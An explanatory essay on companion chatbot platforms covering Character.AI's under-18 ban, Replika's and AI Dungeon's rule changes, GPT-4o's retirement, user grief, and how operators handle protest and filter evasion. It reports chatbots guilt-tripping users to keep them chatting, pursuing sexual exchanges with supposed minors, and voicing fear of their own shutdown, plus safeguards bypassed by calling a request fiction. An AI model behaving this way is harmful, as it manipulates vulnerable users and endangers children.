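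Character.AI apologised to its teenage users and, in a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, acknowledged that most of them used the service creatively and within its rules. It was still removing the chatbot experience for them because it couldn't be confident about its effects.

Character.AI has barred under-18s from creating characters or talking to them since 25 November 2025, though it said they could still read their old conversations. They kept features launched earlier that year, including Scenes, which offers ready-made storylines, and a feed of other users' videos and characters. The main replacement for chat was Stories. As Synnistry's *Character AI Bans Open Chats for Teen Users* explains, a teenager picks characters and a genre, then writes or generates a short premise. The software turns this into scenes, and the teenager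 chooses what happens next from a set of options.

A 15-year-old could therefore still put Wren in a story and decide whether to trust him with the saw, but couldn't tell him that they had failed their exams. Removing the text box doesn't make the content suitable. ParentsTogether, an American parents' group that campaigned against the service, says in *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* that cartoon characters in some Stories act out disturbing or inappropriate scenes.

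Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than a year after losing its teenage users. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's filings attributed the bankruptcy to high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The ban may have cost it some income, but it had been losing money since long before.

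### How well the company has enforced the ban

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the ban. To run one, researchers would open accounts with a stated adult age, use them as teenagers would, and record how many the system caught and how long it took. They would also need adult volunteers to measure how many adults the system wrongly flagged.

The available evidence points to gaps in Character.AI's age checks. Soon after the ban, ParentsTogether reported that the company was checking the ages of existing minors' accounts but not of new accounts registered as adults'. The company had said it would run both new and existing users through its age model. Both statements could be true, because a new account gives the model little information for estimating age. A child could therefore open a new account with a different date of birth.

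The age checks also arrived slowly. On the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb found that verification was available only in the United States, and not yet to everyone there. Australian users didn't get it until early 2026. Anand had conceded from the start that people can get round any age check, but that doesn't explain why a ban announced for every country began without checks in most of them.

The attorneys general's figure of 2.1 million is a count of minors' accounts and includes chat histories from before the ban, so it doesn't prove that the ban failed or show how many minors still talk to characters. Many of those accounts may belong to teenagers who have since lost access or stopped using the app.

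In October 2026, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of Character.AI must address age checks, child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The measures the company outlined in 2026 were mental health resources, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). None of these would show outsiders how many minors the age model finds.

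The ban also gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age. Previously, a 16-year-old who gave their real age got a stricter model, but now they can't chat with characters. One who passes as 18 gets the adult model, which ParentsTogether warns has very few protections for a child. The ban may protect teenagers as a group but leave those who evade it less protected than before.

### The case for the ban

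Common Sense Media argues that under-18s should be kept off Character.AI because teenagers are working out who they are, and they test boundaries and act on impulse more than adults do. The group accepts that role-play can encourage imagination and self-expression, but objects that the people most drawn to experiment with a companion are also the most likely to be harmed by it.

Some characters also make it hard to leave. The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. A follow-up study found that these tactics could increase engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. A 13-year-old may be more likely than an adult to stay up comforting a character that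 sulks when they go to bed, and a filter for sex and violence will not detect this kind of manipulation.

A filter can remove a bad message and still fail to stop the conversation. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* recounts a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and talked to a Character.AI character who said he was 21. After the filter removed a message from a sexual exchange, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat.

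The best evidence for a complete ban may be how poorly a newer restricted model, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, performed. OpenAI launched it on 19 August 2026. According to Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, users are automatically moved to it if OpenAI's system judges them to be under 18. OpenAI also promised to alert parents if a child seemed to be in serious danger. The company has far more money than Character.AI ever had, and its product is an assistant that doesn't offer a gallery of mafia-boss characters, so one might expect it to protect minors more easily.

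Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by an institute at Common Sense Media. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent's, talked for 15 minutes about cutting herself without triggering an alert. On another account, a tester said she needed a plan to end her life. The parents' accounts received nothing, even after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Some other protections worked, but Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reported that most had failed and that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend.

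A second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested four teen accounts in October 2026, each in a different country and linked to a parent's account. Brinsa reports that researchers asked each account the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then continued the other 71 conversations for up to 20 minutes each, often saying that the question was for homework or a story, and 49 of those also produced harmful answers. Two of the four parents received an alert.

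The questions were deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. OpenAI objected that the researchers' method isn't applied consistently across AI products. Still, the protections often failed within 20 minutes when someone said the request was for a story. Conversations on character platforms are already fictional, and users stay much longer.

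Sceptics doubt that age limits will work more than they doubt that chatbots can harm children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban while others questioned how the company would verify ages. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a US technology policy institute, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have already proved ineffective on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. The failed alerts weaken that argument, since parental controls help only if they work when parents need them.

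### What teenagers gain and lose

Namvarpour and colleagues studied what young people wrote about depending on companion chatbots. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words linked to attachment, distress and overuse. A language model then picked out the posts that seemed to come from teenagers and extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of them. Software grouped similar quotations, and two researchers read and sorted the results into 53 topics and seven overlapping themes.

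About 40% of the posts fell under a theme on chatbots as an always available source of support, and about 44% fell under one on the harms of dependence, including guilt, stigma, lost time and trouble at school. The researchers selected these posts for signs of dependence, so the percentages can't show how common either experience is among teenagers.

One user practised romantic conversations with a character and then told their crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns with one, which felt less awkward than with a person. But one user kept choosing the chatbot despite knowing that exams were close, and another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A few had told a character that they were underage, or told it to stop, and it continued its sexual advances.

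Some of these users wanted sensible limits for younger people and no sexual content, but objected to losing everything else as well. One wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that users could support stronger protection and still find an abrupt, total restriction harmful. Users also wanted time to adjust and something to replace what they lost.

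At least one user stopped using a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to check their face, because they feared that hackers might expose them or that someone would identify them. If the user was a minor, the check arguably served its purpose, though by frightening them, and an adult with the same fear would have left too.

The panic attack is a good reason to keep teenagers from becoming so dependent on a website, and an equally good reason not to cut off those who already are. A ban on new teenage accounts could have taken effect at once, while existing users had more than 27 days to stop. That would have prolonged the risks for the heaviest users, so it would have needed a falling time limit and proper crisis support.

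Stories replaced only part of what the ban removed. Teenagers can still invent plots on Character.AI, though with less freedom. But a teenager who used it to describe a panic attack, because writing a scene was easier than telling someone directly, now has to choose from a list of options. Some excluded teenagers looked for chat on smaller sites, which often asked them only to tick a box to prove their age.

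## Changing the rules for users attached to their characters

An adult who has not failed an age check or broken a rule can still lose a character if the operator changes the model, its instructions or the filter.

A new rule on a character platform can take effect in the middle of a story. Suppose a user has talked to Tobias Wren, a ship's surgeon, every evening for eight months, and the operator then trains its model to avoid graphic injury. Wren keeps his name, picture and definition, and the old messages remain, but he may be squeamish about blood in his next reply. The user has no copy of the earlier Wren, because he depended on a model that only the company holds, as well as on the definition and the story so far. By contrast, when a video site bans a kind of video, the remaining videos don't change, and a creator whose video is removed usually still has the file.

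The user also experiences the change through what Wren says. If Wren suddenly won't discuss the leg, the user may feel that Wren has lost interest, whereas a viewer whose favourite series ends knows that a television company cancelled it. This hurts more when the character is a romantic partner.

### AI Dungeon's filter, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 using OpenAI's technology. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI discovered in spring 2021 that some players were generating stories about sex with children and asked Latitude to act immediately.

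Latitude agreed with the ban but had little time to carry it out. In a later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company says it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence. It built its own, switched it on in April, and explained it to players only after they had noticed it.

The filter made some strange mistakes. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and a player whose character, a mother, couldn't hug her children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples that the filter should have caught but didn't.

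These mistakes mattered more because Latitude's staff read flagged stories. The company said that moderators stopped reading if a flag looked wrong, but might go through the player's other private stories if it looked right. A player who had found a security flaw in the game examined 188,000 adventures and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31% of them. Players who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate content but objected to staff reading their stories. One, who used the game to work through their own experience of child sexual abuse, compared the new policy to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

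Latitude also banned players automatically, some by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to train the game's model, and the company later found more in OpenAI's underlying model. The game could therefore introduce forbidden content into an innocent story. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

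In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's new arrangement with OpenAI, under which a request that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Latitude took about four months to reach this less disruptive solution. In its *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, the company now promises that it never moderates unpublished content and that players will see an explanation when the model can't continue. Its *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* still let it change its rules "with or without notice".

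### Replika's update, February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The company had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users in every country. When users flirted, companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

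Replika sold erotic role-play as part of a subscription that cost about $70 a year or $300 for life. Roughly half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit, they described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines.

Seven weeks later, on 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version. The chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Later users never had those partners, so the cut-off was a fair way to decide who had lost something. But a sign-up date does not show a user's age, so the exception still depended on the new age checks.

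### What researchers measured at Replika

De Freitas and colleagues first surveyed 101 people from Reddit's Replika communities. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and found it more supportive and satisfying. They rated only a close family member higher.

In a second survey, 120 users imagined that various things they valued had ceased to exist, and rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The gap between Replika and the brand had a Cohen's d of 0.57, and the gap between the pet and Replika had one of 0.45. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but they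 expected to mourn Replika more. Both surveys recruited from fan communities, and Replika's chief executive helped to post the second, so they provide little evidence about casual users.

To study the update itself, the team collected 12,793 Reddit posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the tone of each post.

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the update | After the update |
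|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a mental health concern | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

Negative posts rose from about 25% to about 38%. No similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor ordinary complaints about updates explain the increase. The effect was large (d = 1.84 compared with 2022), but this figure compares days and doesn't measure how much any one user's mood changed.

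The posts can't prove that the update harmed anyone's mental health. People post more when they are angry, and the people posting in February may have differed from those posting in January. The company was also changing its age checks and may have adjusted its filters several times. The mental health figures come from only 4 posts before the update and 63 after it. The software was also imprecise. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had classified as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. The negativity lasted for nearly a month, but the data end on 28 February, so they can't show when it faded or whether the restoration in March helped.

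The team also surveyed users soon after the update, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. Those who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. The direction of causation is uncertain here as well, because people who already feel low may perceive a bigger change.

An experiment deals with some of these problems. The researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that their app had updated that day. They randomly assigned some to read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, and others to read that it behaved as before. Some in each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

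| Expected mourning, out of 100 | No way back | Could return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the 42-point difference in the first column comes from the imagined change. The option to return reduced expected mourning by about 12 points (d = 0.44), which helped but left much of it in place. The same offer increased expected mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

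Participants also rated how much the companion had lost its identity. In a statistical model, this perceived loss accounted for about 31 points of the effect on mourning (95% confidence interval 23 to 39). That supports the idea that people grieve because the companion no longer seems to be the same one. But participants rated mourning and loss of identity on the same page, so the analysis can't show that the perceived loss came before the mourning.

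The experiment measured what people expected to feel, not their mental health. Most participants had no subscription and saw their companion as a friend, so they may have had less to lose than Replika's subscribers. The experiment could test cause and effect, but only for an imagined loss. The Reddit posts record real reactions, though they can't isolate the cause. The findings are consistent, so the update probably caused at least some of the grief.

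Users can feel a loss even when their companion improves. In a further experiment with 302 users, expected mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was in love with over 600 of them.

### When a company replaces the model

The same team later compared Reddit posts about Replika's change with posts about OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, in work reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT's, used more language suggesting poor mental health, and more often described a total loss. On both services, signs of poor mental health and wishes for the old version's return were more common among people who wrote about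 the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

Replika sells companionship and removed one form of intimacy, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant and OpenAI replaced its whole model, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of change is worse. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts by 381 accounts protesting the loss of GPT-4o, the earlier model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment. Lai concluded that users protested mainly because OpenAI gave them no choice.

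For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) held long interviews with 13 adults who had AI partners, mostly on ChatGPT. They also used 43 survey responses and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for such relationships. About a third of the forum's discussion was about model changes and how to cope with them. The survey respondents thought the AI company influenced their relationship about as much as the companion did, and more than their friends and family did.

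Interviewees generally saw an update as something the company had done to their companion. One respondent called theirs "lobotomized". A few preferred the new model, including one who was glad that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The forum's tone had been getting slightly more positive before GPT-5, then gradually grew more negative afterwards, with little sudden drop. Many interviewees moved their companions to other services, often unsure whether the companions would be the same.

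These people had volunteered to talk about relationships that mattered to them, and anyone who had cancelled a subscription without much concern was unlikely to take part. A wider review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), has similar limits. It covers 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. The studies describe distress resembling a break-up or bereavement, but the reviewers call their conclusions preliminary and say the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder.

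### How to introduce a change

Companies have given users very different amounts of warning. The last case below followed new Chinese rules on emotionally engaging AI. Citing uncertainty about those rules, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the user-created characters in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*).

| Change | Warning | What users had afterwards |
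|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon adds a filter, April 2021 | None | The same game with many wrong blocks |
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | A changed companion, then the old one for earlier users |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little | A new model, then the old one as an option |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models |
| Doubao closes user-created characters, July 2026 | 11 days | Chats they could read until 15 October |

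Advance notice gives people time to save what they can. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo before and after Doubao's closure. During the notice period, about 20% of their 1,719 posts on the subject discussed saving records, 13% discussed moving a character elsewhere, and 43% opposed the closure or asked for the service to continue. One account wrote 222 posts, so these percentages may reflect a few vocal people more than Doubao's users in general.

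Advance notice doesn't prevent grief. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She told Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, that she never got to say goodbye. When OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, protest turned to mourning, according to Sixth Tone. Ling and Zou had no comparison group of users who received no notice, and they call for research on different notice periods. Giving notice is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much it helps or how long the notice period should be.

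A platform should explain what is changing, why, and whether the change is permanent. Like the reason for a blocked message, the explanation should appear outside the story. For example, if a platform decides that Luca Ferrante, the mafia boss, may no longer threaten a user's real family, it could write: "We have changed what all characters may say about real people. Luca's kidnapping plot is still allowed." The user then knows that Luca hasn't rejected them and that the rest of the story can continue. Explaining changes this way makes sense given the findings on lost identity, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test whether an explanation reduces mourning.

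A transition period can include a trial. OpenAI's website said that AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day. If Latitude had tried its filter on 1% of them, about 200 players a day would have encountered the laptop problem while staff fixed it. Such trials are routine in software, but a platform shouldn't use one as an excuse to read private chats.

When a platform has to remove a character, it could also let users choose the day of their last conversation within a fixed period. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships. A forum summary of the paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, says that people generally felt more closure when they ended the relationship themselves. Those people may have been readier to leave, so a scheduled farewell is promising but untested. Character.AI's falling time limit also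 gave teenagers a transition, but there is no controlled evidence that it eased the loss.

Of these steps, only keeping an old version available has experimental support, and the experiment used an imagined update. The results also suggest offering a return to the old version only when something has really changed. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep the old copy if it pays for the computers to run it. A service that rents its model from another company may not be able to, as Latitude discovered.

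An old model may also need new safety limits. After OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, users complained that it refused sexual role-play it used to accept. Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* attributes this to safety updates that followed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A company that restores an old version should say which parts are coming back, and shouldn't promise users the same partner if the limits have changed.

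Export lets users keep their chats and, if the creator agrees, the character definition. Doubao told users to take screenshots or export text. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that neither Doubao nor Qwen offered a way to move a character's accumulated memory to another product, and that Qwen's users lost their chats at shutdown. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) had reported that both services would keep chats viewable for a time. Accounts of the Chinese rules also differ. GMT8 Press says they require providers to let users copy their interaction data, while The Next Web says they give users no right to take it with them. Even under a rule like the one GMT8 Press describes, users could still have to save two years of messages one screenshot at a time.

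A useful export would be a single readable file that other software can open. It would preserve the conversations better than the character. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees moved a companion from ChatGPT to another service and found it "maybe a little less poetic". An export also puts intimate text into a file that someone else might find. No study has tested whether having an export makes people feel better, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* warns against designs that encourage users to keep trying to resurrect an old companion. Users should still be able to decide whether to keep their own words.

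Support for distressed users is the least developed step. At Replika, it was Reddit moderators who posted hotline links. A company could prepare its own support staff, list local crisis services in the announcement, and check that the links work before the change. It should also control what characters say about their own ending. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had companions that expressed panic or fear of disappearing. A user in Sixth Tone's report said that GPT-4o had asked her to think of the next model as "our child". De Freitas argues that a chatbot's simulated distress makes people feel responsible for it, so they find it harder to leave. Instructing characters not to plead is a reasonable precaution, though its effect during a shutdown is unknown.

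### Why attachment is not a veto

Attached users deserve careful treatment, but they shouldn't be able to block a safety change. If they could, the company whose characters were hardest to leave would have the best excuse for never fixing them. The agreeableness that users miss may also be part of the danger. HMP Global's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o* describes clinicians' concerns that highly agreeable chatbots can encourage dependency and validate people too readily.

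Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that regulators should treat emotional dependency as a risk in itself, even if a chatbot never says anything dangerous. It reports that the Chinese closures relieved some parents, while other people mourned characters modelled on dead relatives. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both a companion's vulnerability to closure and the lack of any natural end to the relationship as potential harms. Keeping every character unchanged for ever would avoid the first harm but worsen the second.

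Users can respond that a sudden change may itself be unsafe, and some evidence from Replika supports this. Lee and colleagues also doubt that restricting companionship is the best protection, because people went to great lengths to continue their relationships. But people can value a companion enough to do that even if it isn't good for them.

How much warning users get should depend on what would happen before the change takes effect. If a fault in a model leads to serious harm twice a day, a month's notice would allow about 60 more cases. If a character urges users to kill themselves, the platform should stop it at once and explain why the same day. A switch to a cheaper model, a new tone or a ban on sex scenes between adults can usually wait a month.

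Urgent changes should also be narrow. AI Dungeon had to stop generating sexual content about children, but that didn't require its staff to search a player's other private stories. Italy's order to Replika concerned Italian users and the protection of minors, yet the company removed erotic role-play for adults everywhere without telling them first. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal paper, treats Replika's safety changes as beyond question but criticises the unexplained loss of companions' personalities.

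OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how a company can delay a model's retirement in response to protests without reversing the decision. After users protested in August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. It retired the model in February 2026 despite users' mourning, so those who had wanted to keep it for good got about six more months with it.

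## Responding to protest, evasion and users who leave

Users resist rules in different ways, and moderators can learn something different from each. Suppose a character platform decides that Luca Ferrante, a mafia boss character, may no longer hold the user captive. One user signs a petition. Another tries to work out whether a guard at the door still counts as captivity, and a third tries to get the old scene past the filter. A fourth writes on Reddit that captivity is harmless and that the company should remove the site's vile characters instead. A fifth stops using the app.

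| What users do | What a moderator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complain or petition | What a change cost them, and which explanation failed | How many other users agree |
| Guess at the rules | Where the policy is unclear | Whether a clearer policy would satisfy them |
| Try to evade a filter | Where the filter has gaps, and what people want badly enough to work for | How often they succeed |
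| Apply rules of their own | Which limits users would support | Whether people outside the forum agree |
| Leave | That the service is worth less to them than before | Whether they stopped or went elsewhere |

### Petitions and complaints

An undated petition, *Make Character.AI Filter free!*, asks the company to remove its filter on sexual content and has 2,155 signatures. A second petition, Simon's *Boycott Character.ai*, urges people to stop using the app because of its face and identity checks and has 63 signatures. Even if everyone who signed the larger petition were a current user, they would make up only about one in 5,600 of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users.

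A small petition is weak evidence that everyone else is content, because many people keep their character chats private and wouldn't sign a demand for more sex in them. Still, there is no sign that a boycott did the company much damage. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) lists the chief executive's reasons for the bankruptcy, and a boycott isn't among them.

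A company can learn more from what protesters say than from how many there are. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The largest theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Collective action, such as circulating petitions, made up 10.9%, and users' rights and the governance of AI made up 9.7%. Huiqian Lai's paper on the same campaign, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), reports that some protesters had built the model into their work, and that the loss of choice turned users' grievances into a protest about fair procedure. A company can address much of that complaint by giving notice and explaining the change, without abandoning it.

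In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) looked at how such complaints developed over eight years. From 1.38 million Reddit posts, they kept 3,292 in which the poster disclosed their own romantic or sexual involvement with an AI companion. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three reviewers named each group after reading a sample of its posts.

| Theme | Share of posts | Change in odds per year |
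|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | 31.0% | +19% |
| Platform governance, including filters and policies | 25.7% | +36% |
| Risky or unwanted behaviour by the AI | 20.2% | −41% |
| Users' own behaviour and its consequences | 17.0% | +20% |
| Happy relationships | 6.1% | −30% |

The odds are the number of posts on a theme divided by the number on everything else. If governance made up 20% of posts one year, the odds would be 0.25. A 36% increase would raise the odds to 0.34 the next year, when governance would make up about 25% of posts.

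Governance was the fastest-growing theme, but the reason is unclear. Nine in ten users posted only once, so the trend isn't evidence that individual users grew angrier. Companies may have changed their rules more often, or later users may have come to Reddit mainly to complain. Five forums about Replika and Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts. One, judging by its name, is for adult content on Character.AI, so its members had an obvious reason to discuss the filter.

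### Guessing at hidden rules

In many of the governance posts, users try to work out what the rules are. One user in Chang and colleagues' data had written a sex scene with a character the month before but now couldn't even kiss her neck, and asked whether the company had strengthened the filter. Others wondered whether a paid subscription would restore the intimacy they had lost, and were disappointed when it didn't. Some users who posted about characters' odd behaviour suspected that human moderators were influencing the replies in real time.

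These theories are easier to understand when nobody at the company answers users' questions. Replika users in particular complained that they couldn't reach staff, and several people left a service over this and its unexplained policies. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reports similar frustration among users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who complain that the rules keep changing and that videos disappear without explanation or a chance to appeal. The paper concludes that many of these users accept moderation but object to its opacity.

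A dated public list of rule changes would have helped the user with the forbidden kiss. An entry might read, "We have not changed the rules on romance this month. A fault is blocking some kisses, and we are fixing it." If the company worries that such detail will help people get round the filter, it can publish its rules and examples but keep the filter's scores and thresholds private. Chang and colleagues also recommend explaining changes to intimate features in advance, though they firmly reject intimate services with no moderation.

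Some users will try to evade any filter, and the company's response should depend on what content they want. If users repeatedly try to write a kiss, the filter is probably wrong to block it, and the company should fix the filter. Attempts to obtain sexual content involving children justify closing the account and, where the law requires it, reporting the user.

### Posts are a poor guide to use

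The many complaints about sexual filters may lead moderators to overestimate how many conversations are sexual. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) coded 5,504 posts from eight groups of Reddit users interested in AI companions. Of these, 2,500 were about the writer's own companion, and 970 of those were mainly about the relationship. Among these 970, the main subject was companionship in 452, romance in 445 and sexual role-play in 73 (7.5%).

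That figure measures what people choose to post about. Fabes gave each post a single topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned sex counted as companionship. Some forums ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex scenes with strangers. The study also left out JanitorAI's official forum because Fabes judged it to be mostly announcements and support threads, which removed posts about a large service that allows sexual content. Three language models coded the posts, and all three assigned the same topic to only about half of them.

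Minh Luong, who built a small platform called OpenCharacter and read its users' chats, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that most of the chats were "romantic/sexual roleplays". This conflicts less with Fabes's study than it seems to, because Luong combined romance with sex, and together these make up 53% of the relationship posts in the study. OpenCharacter also attracted people from Character.AI communities and let them use models with few limits, so its users may have wanted sexual content more than most.

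An operator can compare how common a genre is with how many complaints it draws. Its software could label a random sample of conversations by genre and keep only the totals, provided the operator told users about this. Suppose 4% of conversations contain captivity scenes like Luca's, while 60% of complaints concern the new ban on them. The operator would then know that the rule affects a small group who care a great deal about it. It would have reason to check whether the rule is too broad, but not proof that most users oppose it.

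### Rules that users make for themselves

Users who reject a company's rules usually have some of their own. *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025 by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, compares several groups. Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for harmful characters. It also analysed the most popular posts from eight Reddit communities, including CharacterAIrunaways, and read discussions on Discord and the anonymous forum 4chan.

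Reddit users interested in adult characters agreed that nobody under 18 should be on a platform with explicit material. Graphika links this discussion to reports that Character.AI had strengthened its moderation after a young user's death. Some adults may therefore have blamed minors for the filters and wanted them to leave for that reason. A moderator can welcome the support but shouldn't assume that it extends to age checks, because the people who signed the boycott objected to the kind of check that would keep minors out.

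Users agreed much less about fiction. Some on Reddit thought that sexualised characters who appear to be minors went too far, while contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. Graphika found more than 10,000 such characters, nearly all on Chub AI, with just over 100 across the other four platforms. Creators on Chub AI had labelled 7,140 as sexualised girls and about 4,000 as underage characters for sexual scenarios, and the two groups may overlap. These counts rely on search terms and labels, and creators have less reason to label such a character honestly on a site that would remove it, so the real difference between Chub AI and the others may be smaller.

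A company that says it will follow "the community" has to decide which community it means, because user communities differ. The Reddit users' rule on minors was stricter than Character.AI's at the time, since the company still let 13-year-olds chat. The attitude on 4chan was far looser than any responsible platform could adopt.

People who encourage one another's eating disorders had networks on X and Tumblr long before chatbots became popular, and they now share characters that tell users not to eat. If a moderator removes one of these characters, the group can make another. Characters that only spread extremist views seemed to be the work of individuals, and Graphika found no more than 50 hateful or extremist characters on any platform. Removing extremist characters may therefore have a more lasting effect.

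Users can also help each other in ways a filter can't. When people on Reddit worried that a character had become conscious, other users generally corrected them. Users who already do this unpaid could help with moderation.

### Where users go

Some people who leave a platform stop using companion chatbots altogether. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examines why teenagers wanted to give up Character.AI. The most common reason was that they realized how much it was harming their lives. Others left once they had new people to talk to, and some left because they found it too censored. Irritation with the filter may have helped a few in that last group quit altogether. But a post announcing a decision to quit doesn't show whether the writer stuck to it or switched to another app.

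Some users switch to other platforms. Chang and colleagues found that several users who gave up on one platform kept using companion apps. 404 Media reported that people frustrated by filters on Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT often made their own characters on sites like Chub AI, though these sites tended to require more technical skill.

By June 2026, users had easier alternatives. After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for other services, and small developers went there to recruit them. The Bureau interviewed four developers. Dennis Colley of HereHaven said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on the departures and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Luong gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He said they skewed young, but OpenCharacter collected no data on age.

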